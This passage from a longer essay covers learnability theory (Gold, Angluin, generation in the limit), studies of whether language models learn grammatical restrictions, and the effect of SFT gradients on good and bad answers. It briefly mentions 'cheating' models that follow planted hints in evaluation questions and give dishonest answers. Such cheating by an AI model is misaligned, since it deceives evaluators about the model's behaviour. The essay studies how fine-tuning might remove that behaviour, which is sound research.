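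Gold proved that an informant is enough to learn every countable class, meaning every class whose languages can be put in a numbered list. The learner goes down the list and names the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong candidate differs from the target on at least one string, and the informant eventually labels that string. With a text, this method can fail only by settling on a candidate that contains the whole target and something extra, because the text never includes a counterexample to it.

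### Tell-tales

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which classes are identifiable from text. Every language $L$ in the class needs a tell-tale, a finite set $T$ of strings from $L$ such that the class has no language $L'$ with

$$T \subseteq L' \subsetneq L.$$

Once all of $T$ has appeared, the learner can guess $L$ without risk of the guess being larger than the target, because the examples have ruled out every smaller candidate inside $L$. The learner chooses the first candidate on the list that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale has fully appeared. Any candidate missing part of the target is ruled out when an example from that part appears. The learner never chooses a candidate that is too large, because its tell-tale includes a string outside the target.

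The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale in the class above, because any finite set of numbers with largest member $m$ also fits inside {1, …, $m$}. Removing the set of all whole numbers makes the class identifiable, since each finite set is its own tell-tale. A class of infinite languages that overlap can also be identifiable. In the class containing the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, the number 6 alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6. The only other languages that contain 6 are the multiples of 1, 2 and 3, and each of these includes every multiple of 6 along with other numbers.

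Li and colleagues give an example that is close to a prohibition: a class of languages that each contain every possible string except one. A learner can find the forbidden string from positive examples alone by putting all strings in a fixed order and always guessing the first one that has not appeared yet. Every permitted string appears eventually, so the guess eventually settles on the forbidden one.

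But this method depends on perfect data. If a text may contain even one wrong example, the adversary can include the forbidden string once. The text then lists every string, whichever one is forbidden, so no learner can identify the forbidden one. Li and colleagues compare this with learning from pairs of strings, where exactly one string in each pair is permitted and the learner isn't told which. Every correct pair must include the forbidden string, so the learner can find it even if any finite number of pairs are wrong. Such pairs are usually less informative than positive examples, though, and with clean data a learner can identify strictly fewer classes from them. The pairs in preference training carry more information than these unmarked pairs because they mark the better answer.

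Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) note in *Language Generation in the Limit* that a finite list of candidate languages is always identifiable from text. This covers the simplest form of the "she laughed me" problem, where the two candidates are English with the sentence and English without it. The learner can assume the sentence is wrong until somebody says it. However, no fixed number of examples is enough to be sure. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show this with two languages, one containing all strings and the other containing all strings of even length. The next string could have odd length no matter how many even-length strings the learner has seen.

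The cautious learner therefore succeeds without treating absence as evidence of a prohibition. Children and models that already have a fault are not this cautious.

Gold's theorem became part of an argument that much of grammar is innate. As Johnson (2004) describes the argument, if children get no negative evidence, something else must stop them from settling on too large a language, and this is most plausibly an inborn ability specific to language. Clark and Lappin (2011) reply that Gold's results do not entail this. The theorem does show that a learner needs either a restricted set of candidate languages or better data than an adversary would supply. But the restriction doesn't have to be inborn or specific to language, and parents don't choose their sentences to mislead children.

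### When silence becomes evidence

Ordinary speakers tend to use an available form at some typical rate, so a learner who knows roughly what that rate is can treat a long absence as evidence that the form is prohibited. This inference can fail if the speaker is an adversary, who could withhold "donate the library the books" for a million sentences and then produce it.

Suppose a verb is either free, in which case speakers use each of two forms half the time, or restricted to one form. Before hearing the verb, the learner gives a probability of 0.1 to its being restricted to "donate it to them". A restricted verb appears in this form every time. A free verb appears in it $n$ times in a row with probability $0.5^n$. By Bayes' rule, after $n$ uses, all in this form,

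$$P(\text{restricted}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^n}.$$

This is 0.78 after five uses and 0.99 after ten. The odds start at 1 to 9 and double with each use.

This inference depends on the assumption that examples arrive in proportion to use, so that a free verb would have appeared in its other form about half the time. The next table varies this assumption and keeps the starting probability at 0.1.

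| Uses heard, all in one form | Other form expected half the time | Other form expected 1 time in 20 | Other form never expected in this kind of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

In the last column, the learner learns nothing, however many examples it sees, because something other than the verb explains the absence. Boyd and Goldberg's participants seem to have reasoned this way when "proud of himself" forced "ablim" to follow the noun.

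The formula also shows why a preempting use is stronger evidence than a merely entrenching one. Even if "she laughed me" were allowed, it would be rare among all uses of "laugh", so an average use of the verb is only weak evidence against it. People less often describe somebody making somebody laugh, but each description that uses another form is stronger evidence, because "she laughed me" would be more likely to appear there if it were allowed.

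Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *"Ideal learning" of natural language*, showed much more generally that, under weak assumptions, an ideal learner can learn a language from positive evidence alone. This learner prefers whichever hypothesis gives the shortest description of the data. In the verb example, recording which form a free verb took requires one bit per use, while a restricted verb requires none. The restriction starts out 9 times less likely, which adds about 3.2 bits to its description, so it gives the shorter description from the fourth use on.

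A real learner does not start out knowing that free verbs appear equally often in each form. *Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott, 2010) models a learner that infers this from other verbs. The model simultaneously learns how individual verbs behave and how much verbs vary in general. If most verbs in a language appear in only one form, a few examples of a new verb are enough to suggest that it does too.

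Drawing examples at random does not by itself solve Gold's problem. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) reports a 1988 result of Angluin's for examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution that gives every string in the target some probability. If a class is not identifiable from text, then for any learner there is a target and a distribution on which the learner fails to settle on the right answer with probability at least 1/3. This is because permitted strings can be arbitrarily rare. Suppose the target is all positive whole numbers, and numbers above 10 come up only once in a billion draws. The data then look exactly like data from {1, …, 10}. The learner in the verb example avoids this problem because each hypothesis specifies how often a form should occur as well as whether it is permitted.

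### Correct answers without a known boundary

Gold's learner has to identify the whole language, but a speaker only has to produce correct sentences. Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied this easier task, in which a learner that has seen enough positive examples must produce only new strings from the target language. They proved that this is possible for every countable class of languages, including classes that Gold's learner cannot identify.

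They assume that every language is infinite, because a learner would otherwise run out of new strings. The earlier class therefore changes slightly, and the candidates become "all integers from $-n$ upward" for each $n$, plus the set of all integers. The adversary can still keep the learner from identifying the target by showing a lower number whenever the learner settles on a lowest one. But the learner can easily produce correct examples by naming a number one higher than any it has seen, since that number is always new and in the target.

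Their general method, which *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines, also relies on staying well inside the boundary. At each step, the learner builds a chain from the candidate languages that fit the examples so far, with each language contained in the ones before it. It then produces a new string from the last language in the chain. After enough examples, the chain includes the target. The last language is then either the target or a subset of it, so whatever the learner produces is correct, even though it never finds out which language is the target.

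In this sense, a learner can avoid every error without ever seeing one, but the range of its output may shrink. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that their method can produce strings from increasingly sparse parts of the target. Kalavasis and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that makes no false statements but is useless because it only ever outputs "I am a language model".

They therefore asked whether a model can also have breadth, meaning it can produce every correct string and no incorrect ones. They found that this is impossible from positive examples alone for any class that is not identifiable. Their proof covers every generator whose possible outputs a program can determine, including models that write one token at a time. Later work removed that condition for classes that violate a variant of Angluin's requirement.

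Suppose a generator settled on exactly the target. A learner could then check whether each candidate that fits the examples contains a string the generator cannot produce. This would eventually rule out every candidate that is too large, and the examples already rule out those that lack part of the target. The learner would therefore identify the target, which is impossible for such a class. In the integer example, a generator with breadth would have to produce numbers below the lowest one it has seen if the target contains them, and not otherwise.

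A learner with an informant can achieve breadth for every countable class, since it can identify the language and then produce all of it. Kalavasis and colleagues mention an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that learns from positive examples alone, eventually stops making errors, and still covers a substantial fraction of the target.

### Recognizing errors

A developer might also want to know whether a model still makes mistakes. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) treats this question as another version of Gold's game. A detector is given examples of correct statements and can check whether any particular statement is a possible output of the model. It has to decide, in the limit, whether all the model's possible outputs are correct.

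A detector that sees only positive examples can provably tell whether a model produces strings outside the target language for exactly the classes of languages that are identifiable from such examples. If a learner has identified the target, it can search all possible strings for one that the model produces and the target lacks. Conversely, a learner with a detector can identify the target by running the detector on each candidate language as if it were a model's output. The detector eventually flags every candidate that contains strings outside the target, the examples eliminate those that lack part of the target, and the first candidate left on the list is the target.

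If every possible string arrives with a label, detection works for every countable class. The detector reports an error when it finds a string that is labeled incorrect and that the model can produce. If the model makes any errors, one of them will eventually arrive.

Karbasi and colleagues take these results as support for training with human feedback, which is reasonable as a broad point, but the positive result requires far more than human feedback provides. The detector depends on someone labeling an error the model actually makes, and the theorem guarantees this only because the labels cover everything. A few thousand judgments from human raters may not include such an error.

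### When only the harmful part has labels

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) studies a case closer to safety training. The learner sees strings labeled as coming from either an ordinary language or a harmful one. The languages can overlap, and the safe language is the ordinary one minus the harmful one.

They prove that identifying the safe language is impossible in general, even though the learner receives negative examples. They attribute this mainly to gaps in those examples, since some strings may belong to neither language. But the case they construct for the proof has no gaps, because the ordinary language contains every string and every harmful string is eventually labeled. The difficulty there is that no string is ever certified as safe, so a string that has appeared as ordinary may be labeled harmful later. The learner has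 to find the boundary of the harmful language from harmful examples alone, which is Gold's problem with good and bad reversed. An informant solves this by labeling strings on both sides of the boundary.

The paper also argues that producing safe strings is at least as hard as identifying a language, but its general proof has a gap. It assumes that, by some definite time, the examples have eliminated every wrong candidate that does not contain the target. With infinitely many candidates, that time may never come, as Gold's trap shows.

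But the task they define is impossible in general, because the learner must stop answering if only finitely many safe strings exist. A small example proves this. Let the ordinary language be all positive whole numbers. The harmful language is either the even numbers plus every number up to some $n$, or all the numbers. The adversary labels the even numbers as harmful one by one, and each time the learner offers a number as safe, the adversary also labels the next odd number as harmful. If the learner ever stops offering numbers for good, infinitely many safe ones remain, so it should have continued. If it never stops, every number is harmful, so it should have stopped.

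The task becomes possible if every pairing of a candidate ordinary language with a candidate harmful one leaves infinitely many safe strings. The learner then guesses narrowly at the ordinary language and broadly at the harmful one, and produces only strings that are in the first guess but not the second. This case is arguably closer to a real assistant, which nearly always has some harmless reply available. The learner again loses range, because if it overestimates what is harmful, it will avoid some good answers.

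### From the theorems to fine-tuning

These theorems describe what happens when an adversary picks the examples and the learner has unlimited time. Developers pick their own examples and can make them informative, but they have limited time and data. So none of the theorems show that fine-tuning on good answers must fail, or that adding bad ones will make it succeed. Even the encouraging results may not be achievable in practice. *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* shows that correct generation can require too many examples to be feasible, even for regular languages, which are among the simplest that computer scientists study.

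The theorems are also about what a model can and cannot produce. By that strict standard, a typical language model can always produce errors, because no string has zero probability. A developer who wants the cheating models to stop following planted hints would be satisfied with a rate close to zero, which is much easier to achieve than never making a mistake after some point.

The Bayesian calculation is therefore a better guide to fine-tuning than Gold's game. The 1,000 honest answers to questions with planted hints from He and colleagues would give an ideal learner strong evidence that good answers rarely or never follow the hint. If good answers followed it even 1% of the time, the chance of seeing none that did would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. This inference holds even though someone chose the answers for their honesty, as long as the learner is trying to find out what that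 person wants.

Data can't separate two rules that both fit them perfectly. "Never follow a planted hint" and "never follow a planted hint in a multiple-choice question" predict the same 1,000 answers, so more answers of the same kind won't help. The learner's prior assumptions decide between these rules unless the data include examples from outside multiple-choice tests. A negative example helps only if it comes from a case where the rules differ, like the number 8 in Gold's game, so a labeled bad answer to another multiple-choice question wouldn't separate them either.

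SFT does resemble the ideal learner in one respect. Apart from the base of the logarithm, its loss is the length of the description that Chater and Vitányi's learner tries to shorten. If a model keeps giving half its probability to a form that never appears, this adds one bit to its loss on each example. The model can therefore lower its loss by shifting that probability to the forms that do appear.

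An ideal learner would soon overcome an existing habit, even if it started out believing that the odds against a restriction were a million to one. If each example still doubled the odds in favor, they would be about even after 20 examples and better than 99 to 1 after 27. A neural network isn't guaranteed to overcome the habit this quickly, because training changes its weights in small steps that affect many answers at once, and the habit is part of those weights from the start.

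## Do language models learn what not to say from text alone?

Before a language model becomes an assistant, it learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of ordinary text, a stage called pretraining. The text contains plenty of errors, but few are marked as errors, so the model is in roughly the position of a child whom nobody corrects. If it assigns "she laughed me" a lower probability than similar sentences, it must have learned this from what people did write. Models also have an advantage over children as research subjects, because researchers can find out what text a model was trained on and can change it.

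### How to test a model's grammar

Small models can't reliably answer questions about grammar, so researchers look at the probabilities that the models give to words. The surprisal of a word, measured in bits, is

$$S(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_{<t}).$$

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. A sentence's surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of its words. This is the same as its SFT loss, in different units.

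An improbable sentence can be grammatical, like "the bishop juggled eleven turnips". Researchers therefore compare the probabilities of two sentences with nearly the same words, or of the same sentence in two models.

Researchers use a method called controlled rearing, which would be impossible with children, to find out where a model's preference comes from. They train several models from scratch on versions of a text that differ only in certain sentences, which are removed, altered or added. If the models then behave differently, those sentences are the cause.

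### Verbs that resist the passive

Most English verbs that take an object have a passive, but a few don't. For example, "the meeting lasted one hour" can't become "one hour was lasted by the meeting." Leong and Linzen (2026), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, argue that people can't have learned these exceptions just from never hearing such passives. Most people have never heard "the editor was defenestrated by the writer" either, but they accept it.

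Leong and Linzen had English speakers rate 140 pairs of active and passive sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. The passive scored about 9 points lower than the active with verbs like "hit" and "push", but 62 points lower with "last", "require" and "take" in sentences about duration. They then trained five models with the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 100 million words of web text, about as much language as an English speaker has encountered by adolescence. Across 28 verbs, the models' preference for the active correlated closely with people's, at 0.91. A much simpler model, which only counts sequences of up to three words, reached 0.68.

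Ordinary text therefore contains enough information to tell which common verbs resist the passive. But the verbs with good passives were all fairly common, so those passives probably appeared often in the training text, and the test included no rare verbs like "defenestrate". On an older set of ratings for 475 verbs, the correlation was only 0.42, partly because those ratings were less consistent. In *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, Leong and Linzen (2023) had found that OpenAI's GPT-2 models, trained on about 80 times as much text, matched human judgments less well than models trained on 100 million words.

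To find the source of the preference, Leong and Linzen changed the training text. Originally, "drop" had 3,279 active and 1,146 passive uses, while "last" had 723 active and 4 passive uses. They deleted passives of "drop" until it had about 180 actives for each passive, like "last", and trained new models. They did the same for 11 other pairs of verbs. Each time, the gap between the altered verb's active and its passive widened, while the gaps for other verbs didn't change. In most cases the altered verb's gap stayed smaller than that of the verb it was supposed to match, so the ratio can't be the models' only evidence.

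Leong and Linzen count this as support for entrenchment. But the result is weak support for the idea that models learn from absence, because they had deleted more than a thousand examples of "dropped" in the passive. The new models may have assigned this passive a lower probability just because they were trained on fewer examples of it, not because the actives served as evidence against it. An active sentence also describes the same event as its passive, so it could equally count as preemptive evidence.

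Leong and Linzen also tested whether a verb's meaning explains why it resists the passive. The subject of a passive is usually something that the action affects, but in "The meeting lasted an hour", the meeting doesn't affect the hour. They put verbs that resist the passive into active training sentences about affected objects, so that a pilot "lasted" a bomb into the water instead of dropping it. They removed an equal number of each verb's original active sentences to keep its frequency the same. The passives of "cost" and "resemble" became more acceptable relative to their actives, but "last" showed no consistent change. Only 13% of the uses of "last" were active sentences with an object, so the swap changed a small part of the training data for this verb.

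Their last experiment used an invented verb that appeared in the training text up to 2,000 times, always in the active. The more often it appeared, the wider the gap between the probabilities of its active and passive sentences, as entrenchment predicts. But both kinds of sentence became *more* probable, and by about 1,000 examples they were roughly as probable as the same sentences with their original verbs. This isn't surprising, since a model gives a low probability to any sentence containing a word that was absent from its training text. The passive's probability never fell, and the gap grew because the active's rose more.

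The same experiment's results fit the meaning hypothesis poorly. The hypothesis predicts that a verb will have a better passive if it appears in training sentences like "the thief robbed the jewelry store" than if it appears in ones like "the property bordered the national park". Instead, the gap was slightly wider for the first kind of verb (p = 0.049). This is the opposite of the predicted difference, though Leong and Linzen describe it as support for the hypothesis. Their evidence that meaning contributes therefore comes from "cost" and "resemble".

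### Verbs with and without a rival form

In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested larger models and tried to separate preemption from entrenchment. They used pairs of sentences such as "she donated the paintings to the museum" and "she donated the museum the paintings", covering 120 combinations of a verb and a construction. For each verb, they subtracted the average surprisal per word of the conventional sentences from that of the unconventional ones.

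The test covered 14 models, none of which had any training as an assistant. In LLaMA-2 7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the gap was 3.12 bits per word for "donate" and 0.21 for "give", which allows both forms. Across 80 verbs of this type, the gaps correlated at 0.79 with people's choices between the two forms. Larger models did better. In one model family, the correlation rose from 0.52 at 160 million parameters to 0.78 at 12 billion.

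To separate the two hypotheses, Guo and colleagues compared 20 verbs that have an established alternative, such as "donate", with 20 that don't, such as "swim" used to mean making someone swim. The two groups were equally frequent overall, so if entrenchment were the cause, the gaps should be similar. In LLaMA-2 7B, the gap averaged 2.36 bits per word for verbs with an alternative and 0.91 for verbs without one. For eight-word sentences, the conventional version would be about 480,000 times as likely as the unconventional one in the first group, and about 155 times as likely in the second.

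Guo and colleagues credit this design to "Winkler et al. (2015)", apparently by mistake. Winkler, Glauer and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Attention on Judgments of Frequency and Duration*, had people estimate how often and for how long they had seen names and pictures. The design comes from Robenalt and Goldberg, who sorted sentences by whether people agreed on a better way to say them. Guo and colleagues also misdescribe Robenalt and Goldberg's data. They report a correlation of 0.74 with ratings of "24 causative verbs" on a seven-point scale, but the original experiment with 108 people used 28 verbs and a five-point scale. The correlation of 0.79 comes from a different set of human judgments, so this problem doesn't affect it.

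The comparison between 2.36 and 0.91 has a more serious weakness. A verb could enter the first group only if one conventional form made up at least 60% of its relevant uses, while verbs in the second group usually had no form above 45%. A model that had learned how common each form is, but nothing about what to avoid, would still show a larger gap in the first group.

A similar problem affects their statistical analysis, which scores each verb for preemption. If the verb occurs $c$ times in the conventional form and $u$ times in the unconventional one, its score is

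$$\frac{c+1}{c+u+2}.$$

A verb with 1,000 conventional uses and no unconventional ones scores 0.999. A verb with 10 conventional uses and no unconventional ones still scores 0.917, although it provides a hundredth of the preemptive evidence. If it also has 10 unconventional uses, its score drops to 0.5. The score therefore depends mainly on how often the "unconventional" form occurs, and a learner who hears a form has direct evidence that it is allowed.

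This score predicted the models' gaps much better than overall verb frequency did, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.24 when the other measure was held constant. It also predicted people's choices better, at 0.58 against 0.12. These results are good evidence that people and models both prefer the form they have seen more often with a given verb. They are weaker evidence about how either comes to reject a form that never occurs. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their score is only a stand-in for competition between forms with the same function.

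LLaMA-2 7B strongly preferred one form for "cable" and "telegraph", with gaps of 1.82 and 1.74 bits, while people had almost no preference. Guo and colleagues think this is because these verbs survive mostly in old or formal writing, where one form happens to be more common. People seem to discount a skew toward one form when something else explains it, as Boyd and Goldberg's participants did with "ablim", but the model apparently did not.

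### What happened when researchers changed the frequencies

Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) on sentences in which they controlled how often each form appeared. They chose 10 verbs with a moderate preference for the conventional form and ran each version five times. Before fine-tuning, the gap for these verbs was just over 0.9 bits per word.

| Fine-tuning data | Change in the gap (bits per word) |
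|---|---|
| Conventional form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Unconventional form three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Control verbs | +0.03 |

Tripling the conventional form had a larger effect than tripling its rival. Guo and colleagues take this asymmetry as a sign of preemption, because under preemption established forms are especially able to block others, while a model that only follows frequencies should respond equally to both changes.

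But tripling the unconventional form also weakened the preference less than making the two forms equally common, which is odd. If a verb originally appears in the conventional form 60% of the time, tripling the other form makes it twice as common as the conventional one, which should weaken the preference more than a tie does. This result would make sense only for verbs that use the conventional form more than 75% of the time, because the unconventional form would still be less common after tripling. Guo and colleagues call the 10 verbs moderate, and their middle category runs from 55% to 79%, so most of the verbs were probably below 75%.

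Guo and colleagues offer two other explanations for the asymmetry. Pretraining had already favored the conventional forms, so tripling the rival's frequency had to overcome an existing preference. A change to one verb might also have spread to verbs with similar meanings, although verbs outside the experiment barely moved. The first explanation is plausible for the difference between +0.73 and −0.29, but it doesn't explain why equal frequencies had a larger effect than a tripled rival, since both had to overcome the same preference. Guo and colleagues also caution that they used one small model and 20 verbs, and that fine-tuning a trained model doesn't show how it originally acquired its preferences.

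### When the alternative supports the error

All these results concern a gap between two sentences, which can widen without the bad one becoming any less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on "she made me laugh" changes a model's surprisals like this:

| Bits per word | "She made me laugh" | "She laughed me" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| After | 3.5 | 7.5 | 4.0 |

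The gap has grown by a full bit, which looks like preemption. But "she laughed me" has become more likely too.

Wang and colleagues, who counted the uses of "laugh" and "cry" in conversations with children, raise this objection against Guo and colleagues. In the fine-tuning experiment, the condition with the largest effect added more sentences in the conventional form, which would lower that form's surprisal regardless of any change in the unconventional form. The reported change of +0.73 combines the surprisals of both forms, so it can't show whether the unconventional form became less likely.

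The gap is still worth measuring because it indicates which of two wordings a model is more likely to use when describing someone giving books to a library. But preemption is a claim about how learners come to reject the bad form, so testing it requires the bad form's own probability.

Wang and colleagues therefore measured only the bad form. They trained models with 115 million parameters from scratch on about 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. They tested six verbs that don't normally take an object: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". They also reduced every word to its basic form so that a model could pool what it learned from "laughs", "laughed" and "laughing".

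Models trained on the full text had the right preferences. They found "Tommy make Mary laugh" more likely than "Tommy laugh Mary", and for verbs like "hit" they preferred the version with a plain object. The next step was to find out which sentences were responsible. For "laugh", the procedure was as follows:

1. Remove all 99 sentences of the "make X laugh" type, and train a model on the rest.
2. Go back to the full text, remove 99 *other* uses of "laugh", and train a second model.
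3. Compare the surprisal of 100 sentences like "Tommy laugh Mary" in the two models.

The verb appeared equally often in both models' training data, so entrenchment predicts no difference between them. Preemption predicts that the first model will assign a higher probability to "Tommy laugh Mary", because its training data never included the form that should block that sentence. Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with five random starting points for each verb.

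For most of the verbs, the result was the opposite of what preemption predicts. Without "made me laugh", the models assigned "laughed me" a lower probability, so the alternative had been making the error more likely. (One sentence in the results section states the reverse, but the paper's summary and main figure agree with the direction given here.)

Their explanation is that the models treated the alternative as indirect positive evidence, meaning evidence for a form that comes from a different but related form. Many English verbs allow both patterns, as in "he moved the chair" and "he made the chair move". A model that learns this connection can apply it to "laugh", so each "made me laugh" makes "laughed me" a little more plausible. Preemption also depends on similarity, since two forms can compete only if a learner recognizes that they serve the same function. These models seem to have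 learned that the forms are similar without learning that one excludes the other.

Wang and colleagues checked this during training by measuring a model's surprisal for both kinds of test sentence before and after each batch of text that contained "make X laugh". If the forms competed, one should have become more likely as the other became less likely. Instead, the two surprisals mostly moved in the same direction for all six verbs.

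They also reanalyzed the experiment using the gap, as Guo and colleagues had done. By that measure, the same models appeared to show preemption for "go", "laugh" and "sneeze". The alternative had made the good sentence much more likely and the bad one somewhat more likely, so the gap widened even though the bad sentence had not become less likely. Much of the disagreement between the two studies may therefore come from the measure.

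A weak preemption effect did appear when Wang and colleagues removed all 7,452 sentences of the "make X do something" type, for every verb at once. The bad sentences then became slightly more likely than when the researchers removed an equal number of other sentences. The effect was nearly as strong for most of the verbs, with "laugh" the main exception, when they removed these sentences only for verbs that never take an object. The models could then still connect "made the water boil" with "boiled the water", so losing that connection probably doesn't explain most of the effect. It seems that "made her cry", "made him sleep" and many similar sentences together make models slightly less likely to use any verb of this kind with an object, even though the sentences for a single verb don't.

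The reverse effect for single verbs is tentative. For "smile", the experiment depended on 15 sentences out of about five million. When Wang and colleagues repeated it with ordinary word forms, split into pieces as in most language models, the effects for "smile" and "sneeze" changed direction. They tested one construction and one small type of model, and a larger model trained on more text could behave differently. Many of the sentences they removed may not have been preemptive, because "laughed me" would not have suited the situation anyway. Even so, none of this is evidence that models use the alternative for a particular verb to rule out an error with that verb.

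A model may need information about the situation being described in order to learn what not to say. A child can often see what a speaker is describing, but a model trained on transcripts gets only the words. Wang and colleagues point out that an earlier neural network did show both preemption and entrenchment, but its designers had given it hand-coded information about meaning. Meaning also mattered in Samara and colleagues' experiments, where people learned from a form's absence only when the two forms meant the same thing.

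### What happens with new words

A model that has really learned a restriction should apply it to words it has never seen. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented words. They also tested whether models could extend a construction to a new word.

The models were fairly good at stretching the meaning of a new word. They read four sentences that presented a "glempkit" as a kind of container, followed by "then he sipped the glempkit". This makes sense if "glempkit" refers to the container's contents, as "bottle" does in "he drank the bottle". The alternative was a story in which someone "chipped" an invented substance as if it were a container. Two human judges preferred the first kind of story 94% of the time. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so 85% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 75%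 of the time. Most of the smaller models were closer to chance.

Language models were much less likely than people to avoid putting words like "asleep" before a noun. Bonial and colleagues tested this by adapting Boyd and Goldberg's first experiment, in which adults avoided this order and did the same with invented words. Each model chose between sentences like "the asneld cat purred" and "the cat that was asneld purred". For comparison, it made the same choice for invented words with a different form, such as "blelming". The table shows how often people and models put each kind of word before the noun.

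| | Real a-words | Other real adjectives | Invented a-words | Other invented adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults (Boyd and Goldberg) | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.5% | 85% | 42.5% | 50% |

All four models avoided "the asleep cat", but none avoided "the asneld cat" as much as people did. For invented words, people's two rates differ by 26 points, while the models' differences are small or go the other way. GPT-5.4's apparent preference for "the asneld cat" amounts to four items out of 40, so it could easily be chance.

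These four models were also trained as assistants, so they aren't pure cases of learning from text. But Llama-3.1-8B base, which was only pretrained, showed a similar split. It gave "the asleep cat" a lower probability than "the sleeping cat", but did not extend this pattern to invented words. It had evidently learned something about "asleep" from text alone, but may have learned it for individual words rather than as a general rule.

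Models could recognize the restricted category and still not follow the restriction when choosing a sentence. When Bonial and colleagues asked directly, GPT-5.4 classified 19 of 20 invented a-words as restricted and all 20 of the others as ordinary.

This tests whether models extend a category, and it provides little evidence about whether they learn from preemptive examples. No model read "the cat that was asneld" before making its choice. Such examples had a large effect on Boyd and Goldberg's participants, but Bonial and colleagues did not test equivalent ones on models. They mention work by Misra and Kim in which models learned the limits of a new verb after reading it in one of two competing forms.

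The title of Bonial and colleagues' paper says that models "do not preempt", which is also too strong for their third experiment. That experiment used short stories containing invented verbs, one meaning something like "sell" and another something like "haul". English speakers say "she sold her sister the document" but avoid "she hauled her sister the document". GPT-4o-mini chose the "sold her sister the document" pattern 35% of the time for the selling verb and 12.5% of the time for the hauling verb, close to its 40% and 10% for real verbs. GPT-5.4 showed a smaller difference in the same direction, and the other models showed little or none. Bonial and colleagues suggest that this restriction may be easier to extend to new verbs because it applies to a class of meanings, whereas nothing about the meaning of "asleep" explains why it can't go before a noun.

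They attribute the failures to the way models learn, because text does not record the combinations that speakers avoided, and predicting the next word provides no direct signal about them. But it does provide some signal. Training on "she donated the books" makes "books" more likely after "she donated the" and makes other words that could have come there, including "library", less likely. The signal is less specific for "she made me laugh", which differs from "she laughed me" starting at the second word. Training on it makes "laughed" less likely after "she", but "she laughed" is also a good sentence. It does provide evidence about what can follow "laugh", but so does any other use of the verb.

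Fine-tuning data for an assistant are better in this respect because the prompt supplies the situation, and an honest answer to the question about evaluation apprehension appears where the cheating answer would have been. The good answer therefore competes directly with the bad one, though training on it can also make similar answers more likely.

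## What does training on good answers do to the probability of bad ones?

There is a simple argument that training on good answers is enough. Probabilities sum to one, so a model that learns to give the good answer 99% of the time can give the bad one at most 1% of the time.

This is correct once the good answer has nearly all the probability, but fine-tuning often stops well before then. Until that point, the good answer can gain probability from answers other than the bad one.

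### How one training step moves three answers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the good answer with probability 0.20, the bad answer with 0.50, and all other answers together with 0.30. For simplicity, we treat each of these as a single option. The network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

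With the good answer as the target, the SFT loss is

$$L = -\log \pi_{\text{good}} = -z_{\text{good}} + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The bad answer has no term of its own in this loss, but its logit is part of the sum. Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} \pi_i - 1 & \text{for the target} \\ \pi_i & \text{for every other answer.} \end{cases}$$

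Training moves each logit in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 1, the good answer's logit rises by 0.8, the bad answer's falls by 0.5, and the logit of the others falls by 0.3. The new probabilities are 0.46 for the good answer, 0.31 for the bad one and 0.23 for the others. The bad answer has lost more than a third of its probability, although nobody marked it as bad. SFT lowers the logit of the most common wrong answer the most, because each wrong answer's logit falls in proportion to its current probability.

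### When good and bad answers share features

This calculation assumes that each logit can move independently. In a real network, the same weights affect many answers, so raising one answer's logit also raises the logits of similar answers. The honest and cheating answers to the MIT prompt, for example, discuss the same options in the same format and contain much of the same reasoning.

Suppose the good and bad answers have an overlap of 0.9, meaning that any push on one logit moves the other by 0.9 times as much. The other answers share nothing with either. The same training step now changes the logits as follows:

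- The good answer's logit rises by $0.8 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.35$.
- The bad answer's logit rises by $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.22$.
- The logit of the others falls by 0.3, as before.

The good answer's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and the bad answer's from 0.50 to 0.55, while the other answers' combined probability falls from 0.30 to 0.20. A measure of relative preference would show an improvement, because the bad answer is now 2.2 times as probable as the good one, down from 2.5. If there had been only two possible answers, the bad one could not have become more likely. With these starting probabilities and this step size, the bad answer's probability rises whenever the overlap is above about 0.7.

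The overlap is a simplified version of a term in an analysis by Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They ask how a training step on one text changes the model's predictions for another. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change is approximately

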